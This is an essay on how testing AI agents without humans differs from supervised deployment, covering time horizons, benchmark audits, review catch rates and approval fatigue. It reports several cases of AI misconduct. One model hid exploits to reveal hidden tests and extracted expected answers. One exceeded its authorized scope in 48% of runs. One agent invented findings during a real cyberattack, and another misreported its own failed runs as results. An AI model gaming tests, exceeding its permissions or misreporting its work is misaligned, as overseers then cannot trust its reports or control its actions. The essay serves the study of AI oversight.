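# Testing AI agents alone and using them under supervision: what the difference does to risk estimates

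## What a test without people leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Developers and outside evaluators test agents to estimate what they could do, including what harm they could cause. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to basing their safety measures on the results of tests for specific capabilities.

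Most of these tests are autonomous evaluations, in which the agent gets a task and works to the end with no human reply, approval or interruption. Most agents in real use work in some form of supervised deployment, where a person can approve, question, interrupt or review what the agent does. Oversight is anything a person does to check or redirect an agent before, during or after its work. A deployment can be supervised and still have very little oversight, for example when an engineer could stop the agent at any moment but isn't watching it.

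Risk estimates based on autonomous evaluations describe agents working without people, and most users never run them that way. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the estimates too high or too low. Their disagreement is easier to follow once we know exactly where the tests leave people out.

### One run, from task statement to score

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, list munge_data among their tasks. The agent has to write a short program that converts data files from one layout to another. Nobody supplies the conversion rules, so the agent has to infer them from example files. Skilled people take about 56 minutes to complete the task.

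The run begins with a written task statement, generally the same one that METR gives to its human testers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds the files it needs and nothing whose loss would matter. A program called the scaffold connects the model to its tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. METR chooses the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, where it also fixes spurious failures, before moving to the main set. Its scaffolds include Claude Code and Codex, which engineers also use at work, with a person at the keyboard.

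During the test, no one supervises the agent or answers its questions. If the example files leave a conversion rule ambiguous, the agent can look again, guess or give up. It continues until it submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A program then scores the result. For tasks with a sliding score, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance and counts anything below it as failure. It runs each task six times, for a total of about a thousand runs per evaluation.

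After the runs finish, METR searches them for reward hacks, cases where the agent got its score by a trick, and several human reviewers check the suspicious ones and can change the score. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's reviewers could correct the scores for such runs but could not intervene during them, so the runs don't show what the model would have done after someone told it to stop.

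### A similar job at work

A database migration is a similar, ordinary job. In this invented example, a company stores each customer's name in one column of a live database and wants to split given names and family names into two columns. An engineer gives the work to a coding agent and can step in at six points.

1. She sets the task. Her request is two sentences long. She also decides what the agent can reach: the code, a copy of the database, perhaps the live one. In METR's procedure the evaluator settles all this beforehand.
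2. She approves the plan. The agent reads the code and proposes to add two columns, copy the names across, switch the application over and delete the old column. She tells it to keep the old column, because a monthly finance report still reads from it. Nothing in the code mentions that report.
3. She approves an action. Before it runs the copying script on the live database, the agent shows a permission prompt, a request that she allow one specific action. She can refuse, or make it try the script on the copy first.
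4. She answers a question. Some four hundred customers have only one name, and the agent asks which column it should go in. In munge_data the agent would have to find the rule in the examples or guess.
5. She interrupts. The script locks the customer table and the checkout page hangs, so she stops it and asks for smaller batches. An autonomous run also has a stopping mechanism, the token and time limits, but these take no account of what the agent is doing.
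6. She reviews the result. She reads the changes, compares row counts, opens a few records. This is the nearest thing to METR's scoring, except that she can send the work back and the agent then has another go.

Any of these six points can be missing. The user can switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without permission prompts. She can leave the checking to an automated reviewer, a model that blocks actions it judges dangerous. Or she can click "yes" without reading the prompt. A deployment with all six points on paper may in practice be close to METR's sandbox, except that the agent is working on a real database.

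She protected the company from the agent by stopping the script, but she also made the agent better at its work by mentioning the finance report and settling the question about single names. If the job had been harmful and she had been a willing participant, the same kind of help would have made the agent more dangerous. An autonomous evaluation removes both the restraint and the help, so one cannot tell from the design alone whether it overestimates or underestimates the risk.

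Tests also leave out other things, mainly prior context and messy goals. On a small set of METR's internal coding jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. They also rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes during the work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. This section is about the absence of a person, which overlaps with these gaps because the engineer knew about the finance report. But an agent could still have every document the company owns and work alone, or have a supervisor while doing a tidy test task.

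### Capability, permission and use

People use "autonomy" to mean at least three things: what an agent can do alone, what it has permission to do alone, and what it does alone in use.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, give a precise definition of the capability. They split recordings of agents' work into meaningful steps and take the number of the smallest steps in a task as its complexity, *k*. They then compute the success rate SR(*k*) at each level of complexity and choose a threshold *H* for acceptable reliability:

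$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \ge H\}$$

Suppose *H* is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 90% of three-step tasks, 82% of four-step tasks and 60% of anything longer. Its autonomy is 4, because four steps is the longest task length at which its success rate reaches *H*. This score does not account for whether anyone would let the agent attempt a four-step task on a live database.

Evaluators can check an agent's permissions by inspecting the software around the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code, the program that runs the model and links it to its tools, without running the agent. The method scores the impact the agent can have and the oversight it works under, and the paper demonstrates it on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications. Scoring the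 code costs less than a live test and avoids the risk of running the agent. But an inspector who finds the line of code that asks for approval before a database write cannot tell from it whether the engineer reads the request.

Researchers have used records of real work to measure how long agents run between human interventions, which is evidence of what agents do alone in use. What an agent can do, what it is permitted to do and what it does alone can differ widely. The migration agent might be capable of the whole job, have permission only to edit files, and do nearly everything by itself on a busy Friday with auto-approve on. Low capability doesn't make wide permission safe, because an agent too weak to finish a migration can still delete a table.

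### Time horizon

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

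To get a time horizon by the method of the 2025 paper, METR first times skilled people on its tasks, then runs the agent on them and fits a curve:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *t* is the task's length, measured as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. The values of *h* and β come from the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

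The slope usually gets too little attention. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A factor of five gives β ≈ 0.86 (with natural logarithms), and such an agent would succeed on about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. Whether the same factor holds for current models is an open question, but if it did, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours.

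The "27 hours" is how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent can work unattended, and METR says this explicitly on its page on time horizons. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. An agent could also work unattended for much longer than its time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a one-hour horizon could work through them for days.

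Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 about misreadings like this one. He described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. He then asked whether an agent with a three-year horizon could carry out a three-year project with no feedback at all, or only with the feedback a manager normally gives. He said there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human. However precisely the horizon is measured, it doesn't show the difference between a supervised agent and an unsupervised one. Kwa also warned against assuming that a doubled horizon means doubled automation. Even if the agent needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complex, and each will take a person longer to sort out.

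The measurement is also not very precise. Kwa cited Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Long tasks were scarce, with only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's suite taking eight hours or more. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, but still warned that measurements above 16 hours on it were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates.

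Two recent reanalyses suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is solid but that any particular horizon is a rough figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

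Time horizons are much shorter on real work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with figures extrapolated from METR's chart through a general capability index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and part from the context and messiness of real work. The comparison cannot isolate a supervisor's effect.

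### How far benchmarks include oversight

Benchmarks other than METR's suite might have filled the gap. Two audits from 2026 offer indirect evidence on whether they did.

Wang and colleagues sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks and had a language model match each one to the kinds of work and the skills listed in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. On 90 examples, the model's matches agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time. The benchmarks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%. The benchmarks barely covered "Interacting with Others", one of the four broad groups of skills, although most jobs involve it.

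That is suggestive, but the audit classifies tasks by subject. A task to draft an email to a colleague could count as interaction even if no colleague replies, and a coding task could include a supervisor without its label changing. Wang and colleagues did not record whether anyone could approve the agent's actions, interrupt it or answer its questions.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly, but with a much smaller sample, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They audited 16 benchmarks, 11 in the main study and 5 in an extension. Two trained outside coders scored each benchmark for eight properties, giving 0 if the property was absent, 1 if it was partial or incidental and 2 if the benchmark explicitly measured it. The coders' agreement was high (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was 0.87).

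Two of the eight dimensions cover parts of oversight. Verification support is whether a model's output helps the user check it, for instance by flagging what is uncertain. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on this dimension. Process steerability is the user's control over how the model reaches its answer. In the main study, only τ-bench scored above 0 on it, with a 1. In τ-bench, an agent with tools serves a customer under a company's rules. The user's control was indirect, and the benchmark's own scoring did not measure it.

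The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the 16 benchmarks test chat answers for qualities like truthfulness or instruction following, and were never meant for agents. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose them for relevance to their argument, without aiming for full coverage, and the coders scored borderline cases as 0. Some agent benchmarks do include real people or simulated users. But neither audit found that benchmarks commonly score how well an agent works under supervision.

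The same paper describes the behaviour of a deployed system as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding around it and *C* is the context, which includes who oversees it and how. An autonomous evaluation fixes *C* so that nobody oversees the system. An experiment in the paper gives reason to doubt that a standard allowance for the effect of supervision, the same for every model, could correct for this afterwards. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four scaffolds, and coders assessed the 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had been used. A scaffold that told the model to help the user verify its answers raised one model's verification score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

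## The view that tests without people overstate risk

On one view, autonomous evaluations make agents look more dangerous than they are at work. The argument has three premises:

1. Harm needs an action that someone or something carries out.
2. Deployed agents act under permissions and review, and people can often undo what an agent has done.
3. These controls stop a large share of bad actions.

It follows that a test without the controls counts harms that would not happen in use.

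In the earlier example of the engineer and her customer database, the agent decides to delete the old name column both in a sandbox and at the company. In the sandbox, with nobody present, it deletes the column and the evaluator records a destructive action. At the company, the engineer refuses permission, and the finance report keeps working. If she had clicked "yes" by mistake, she could have restored the column from a backup.

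The size of the overstatement depends on a few quantities. Let *a* be the rate at which the agent attempts harmful actions. The review rate, *r*, is the share of its actions that go to a person for checking. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of harmful or wrong actions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Finally, *u* is the share of the remaining harmful actions that people undo before any damage follows. Then

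$$\text{harm rate} = a\,(1 - rc)(1 - u)$$

In an invented example, an agent attempts a harmful action in 10 of every 1,000 jobs. People check 80% of its actions, stop 75% of the harmful ones they see, and undo half of what gets through. Two jobs in 1,000 then end in harm, so a test that counts all ten attempts overstates the rate fivefold. If people stop only 10% of the harmful actions they see, 4.6 jobs in 1,000 end in harm, and most of the remaining reduction comes from undoing. The calculation assumes that the agent attempts harm equally often with and without supervision, and that harmful actions reach a reviewer as often as harmless ones. Reviewers would see a larger share of the harmful actions if permission prompts appeared only for risky commands, and a smaller share if the agent did its damage through many innocent-looking commands.

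Published results sometimes come from tests run without the controls used in production. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% is a fair measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol tends to do when nothing stops it, but estimating a rate of harm among customers would require knowing how often the safeguards stop it.

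### Harms that the controls miss

The premise that harm requires an action is true only if "action" includes statements and omissions. If the agent wrongly tells the engineer that nothing uses the old column, she may delete it herself, and no permission prompt will appear. An agent watching for intruders can do harm by failing to report one. Controls that screen an agent's actions one at a time do little to prevent either kind of harm.

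Some deployed agents work without the controls that this argument assumes. Users can switch on auto-approve, so finding out how often people are actually involved requires usage data, not just a product's default settings. Even a fully supervised agent may have a supervisor who wants the harm, such as a fraudster who reviews every message his agent writes. The argument therefore applies to accidents and misbehaviour by the agent, but not to deliberate misuse by the person supervising it.

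People can't undo every harm an agent causes. The engineer can restore a deleted table from a backup, but she can't recall customer records that the agent has sent to a stranger. Risk estimates matter most for severe harms, and many of those are hard to reverse, so *u* is probably smallest for them.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes a broader position that lends the argument some support. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Testing an agent alone in a sandbox comes close to studying it as such a species. Anyone who thinks of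 AI as a normal technology will want to know about the workplace around the agent before drawing conclusions from the test.

The position does not depend on AI being weak. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had moved towards their thesis as a result might not have understood it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. But they claim that human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society changes.

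This supports the overstatement argument less than it might seem to. Slow adoption reduces the number of agents at work, and so the total harm, but it doesn't make any one agent's supervisor more likely to notice a bad command. The bottlenecks can also change, and Kapoor and colleagues want to ease some of them. In medicine, for example, clinical trials may delay new drugs for years however quickly AI finds candidates, so they ask how drug testing could become faster. They also favour a broad set of defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one part, and call society's resilience the most neglected of them. They would have little reason to say that if they thought existing controls already stopped most harm.

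In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) goes further, writing that he has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do any given thing that a human does, including managing other AIs. He suggests teaching AI a task by paying people to record themselves doing it, then training on the recordings. Reviewing an agent's work is a task like any other. If companies hand it to models, the number of human reviewers is no longer a bottleneck, and any protection that came from slow human review is lost. Companies may not let AI do the reviewing even if it could, but the auto-approve setting shows that some users will give up review even without a replacement.

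### Work that passes the tests and fails review

Tests may overstate what agents can do for a separate reason. Most score work automatically, and a program may accept work that a person would send back. If so, anyone who estimates risk from those scores starts by overrating the agent's ability.

METR tested this in a March 2026 study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. An agent writes a code change to resolve each issue, and the change passes if it satisfies a set of automatic tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each change or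 asked for revisions and gave a reason.

Maintainers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68% to correct for this, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets a corrected score of 50%. Corrected merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

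The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the problem. The share they accepted hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would earlier have failed the automatic tests now failed only on code quality. Merge rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, though that finding is fragile. If only the models that led the field at their release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Every model in the study is now more than a year old.

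The conditions differed from ordinary review in some ways that favoured the agents and others that disadvantaged them. The maintainers worked on old versions of the code and without the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

More importantly, METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the faults. A maintainer who asks for changes also tells the agent what to fix. The study is good evidence that automatic scores overstate how well unaided agents do by a maintainer's standard. It doesn't show whether an agent and a maintainer working together would score above or below the automatic score.

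### The same gap in office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has looked for a similar gap in its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee gets. It had one attempt per task and no human help, so this too was an autonomous evaluation. However, people judged the results by the standard they apply to colleagues.

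Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading rubric. If a human had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A colleague might have spotted the problem by asking why so many answers were blank.

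Newer models gave a similar result. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This makes it hard to correct benchmark scores with a standard discount, because these two models would need very different ones.

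Agents still do worst on open-ended work when people judge the results. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But scores from human judges are rising too. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If risk estimates are discounted by an amount calculated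 from last year's models, the discount will probably be too large for this year's.

How much this evidence should lower an estimate of risk depends on whether the harmful work has to meet human standards of quality. An exploit, a piece of code that breaks into a computer, only has to get in, and an automatic test measures that quite well. Ugly code that a scikit-learn maintainer would reject can still delete a database. Human standards matter more for dangers that require long, open-ended work of high quality, most clearly the automation of AI research. There, the results from Epoch and from Kapoor and colleagues are a reason to discount scores from tests with easily checked answers.

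### Whether a reviewer's presence means that review works

The premise with the least support is that oversight stops a large share of bad actions. METR's maintainers refused many changes, but this doesn't prove that human review works, because they also refused about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. A reviewer who refuses that often will stop a lot of good work along with the bad, and few companies would accept that for every command an agent runs.

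The maintainers also had unusually good conditions. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and reviewing was their whole job. The engineer with the database has her own work to finish and may see dozens of permission prompts in a morning. METR also didn't plant sabotage for the maintainers to find. They were looking for code that didn't belong in their project, not for sabotage written to look harmless.

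It isn't clear that automated reviewers would reliably catch an agent's dangerous actions. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That result concerns quality, and a model might still recognize a dangerous command from another copy of itself. But it is a reason to measure how often reviewers catch such commands before relying on automated review.

To measure *c*, the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches, researchers have to slip known bad actions into the reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer stops. If nobody can undo the damage, oversight halves the harm only when *c* times *r*, the share of actions reviewed, reaches one half. Reviewers who check every action would have to catch half of the harmful ones, and reviewers who check half of the actions would have to catch every harmful one they see.

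## The view that tests without people understate risk

The opposite view is that a person can make an agent more dangerous than it is alone. This could happen in three ways. People can supply what the agent lacks, allowing a harmful project to succeed when the agent alone would have failed. Supervision can weaken until it is only nominal. And some harms, such as the loss of a skill, happen to the people who work with agents, so a test without people can't detect them.

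In the earlier formula for the harm rate, *a*(1 − *rc*)(1 − *u*), people can reduce harm but not add to it, so the result can't exceed *a*, the rate at which the agent attempts harm.

### What a person adds

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. The agent has a 95% chance at each of the first nine but only a 5% chance at the last, which takes a kind of judgment it is bad at. Alone, it finishes the project about 3% of the time, so an evaluator who tested only the agent would report that it nearly always fails. If a person does the last step instead, with a 95% chance of success, the two of them finish about 60% of the time. The numbers are invented and assume that each step fails independently of the others, but they show how a person who does only one of the ten steps can raise the success rate nineteenfold.

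Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case with a similar division of labour. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

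In its full report on the case, Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. They chose the targets and authorized the main escalations and the choice of what data to take. In one stage, the agent worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next move.

Those minutes mattered because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In an autonomous evaluation, the same agent might have built on its own false findings until it hit a limit, and the evaluator would have recorded a failure. The operators also lied to Claude about the purpose of the work. An evaluator who asked for the same thing openly might have recorded a refusal.

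Some outside experts doubt the AI did so much. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, calls the operation "a hybrid model" and questions the 90% figure. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds many of the details plausible but thinks the account is probably overstated. If they are right, the case is an even better example of a person supplying what the agent lacks, because a test without people would have left out more of what made the attack work.

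However, the case has no control group, because nobody ran the campaign without the people or without the AI. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same networks without AI, only more slowly. The attack partly succeeded with a small amount of human work, but we don't know that it would have failed without that work.

Other attackers have since adopted the same way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it can see only misuse of its own models, so we can't infer from them how common such attacks are.

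The main objection to this mechanism is that agents need less help as they improve. An agent that can do all ten steps gains little from a partner, and the rapid growth in METR's time horizons suggests that the need for one will keep shrinking. The people whose help is scarcest also have the least need for an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in tests of chemical and biological misuse, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A novice therefore can't simply fill the gaps in an agent's expertise.

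That objection is stronger when the person supplies expertise than when they supply access. An agent may be unable to open an account, make a phone call or walk into a building, however skilled it becomes, but almost any accomplice can do these things for it.

### The operator who only watches

The second mechanism concerns how supervision changes over time. An engineer who hands a database migration to an agent may read every permission prompt in her first week but not after a year. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches it, ready to take over if something goes wrong.

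Designers automate a plant partly because they consider the operator unreliable. But they leave the operator every task they couldn't work out how to automate, often with little thought about how to support that work. Bainbridge argued that this undermines the operator in several ways.

Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants make operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but she observed that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

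Operators also lose skill. An expert who has spent years monitoring a plant may have become a beginner again at controlling it by hand. He will have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never get the experience of running plants manually, which was how the operators of her day had learned.

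Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in within a minute doesn't have time to do this.

Finally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for the operator to check a machine that the company installed because it makes better decisions than he does. He can't follow its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how he could tell which ones to accept.

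She proposed several practical remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest spending on training.

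### From control rooms to coding agents

Bainbridge's operator had too little to look at, whereas an agent's user usually has too much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the result is much the same, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper connects earlier research on automation to agents and reports no new experiment.

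They describe a user who has to supervise the agent while doing her own job. She faces repeated requests for approval and long plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than she can read them. After a while she approves without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

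Users who hand tasks to an agent also get less practice at the work. They have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question an answer, and newcomers may never learn to do the task well enough to judge the agent's output. When something goes wrong, developers can be so unfamiliar with the code that they struggle to find even simple faults.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how users respond. If a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever users approve work they would have rejected after a careful check.

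Their remedies are divided between the developers of agents and the organizations that use them. Developers can make users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, require explicit verification before consequential steps, and group related changes so that a person can review them together. Organizations can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and stop setting output targets that penalize careful review. They can also choose reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

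One proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A few planted errors can be enough to measure attention, though not to sustain it. But an organization that plants many could make reviewers stop trusting the agent, as Bainbridge warned. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and that monitoring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance.

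They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but their evidence of lasting harm is weaker. It includes developers' own accounts and a brain-activity study of people writing essays, a task quite different from reviewing an agent's commands. People may also have good reason to check an agent's actions less closely if it has become more reliable. Telling justified trust from fatigue would require measuring the catch rate over months.

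### Whether worn-out supervision is worse than none

Even if supervision weakens as Mitchell and colleagues fear, autonomous evaluations don't necessarily understate the risk. In the earlier invented example, supervision cut the number of harmful jobs from 10 in 1,000 to 2. Suppose a year of approvals lowers the catch rate from 75% to 10%, and the engineers forget enough that they can undo only a fifth of what gets through instead of half. Harm then rises to about 7.4 jobs, nearly four times as many but still below the 10 that would be counted in a test without people.

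Supervision weakens over time, which is a strong reason not to lower a test's risk estimate on the grounds that a person will supervise the agent in use. This weakening would show that the estimate itself is too low only if poor supervision were worse than none, which it might be in a few ways.

A company may give an agent access to its live database only because an engineer is supposed to be watching. If she isn't watching, the company is taking a risk it would have refused to take with an agent it knew was unsupervised. The training loop could also raise *a* itself, by producing agents whose mistakes are harder to spot. And if the staff can no longer do the work by hand, an outage that used to last an afternoon could last for days. These effects are all plausible, but nobody has yet shown how large they are, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential".

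### Harms that happen to the person

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Kulveit, Leech and colleagues criticise the general practice of testing AI alone. They argue that benchmarks comparing an AI working alone with a person working alone steer developers towards replacing people, and that researchers should evaluate people and AI as teams. They would keep standalone tests for basic screening and reserve studies with real participants mostly for systems close to deployment.

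Most of their case concerns jobs and the direction of AI development. They argue briefly that some dangers arise only when people and AI interact, and that for misuse, looking at the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks". They don't estimate the size of the underestimate, but they list things that a team evaluation could measure and a solo test can't, such as whether people rely on the AI appropriately, keep a sense of control and learn anything.

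Deference is one such harm. If an agent gives bad advice in a sandbox, the evaluator can record that the advice was bad, but not whether anyone would have followed it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. Simulated people are not a full substitute for real ones. Anthropic classed a test of AI-run influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

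Anthropic tested loss of skill directly in a randomized controlled trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request, and the others worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

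The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others. They had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding out why code is wrong, which is also a large part of reviewing an agent's code.

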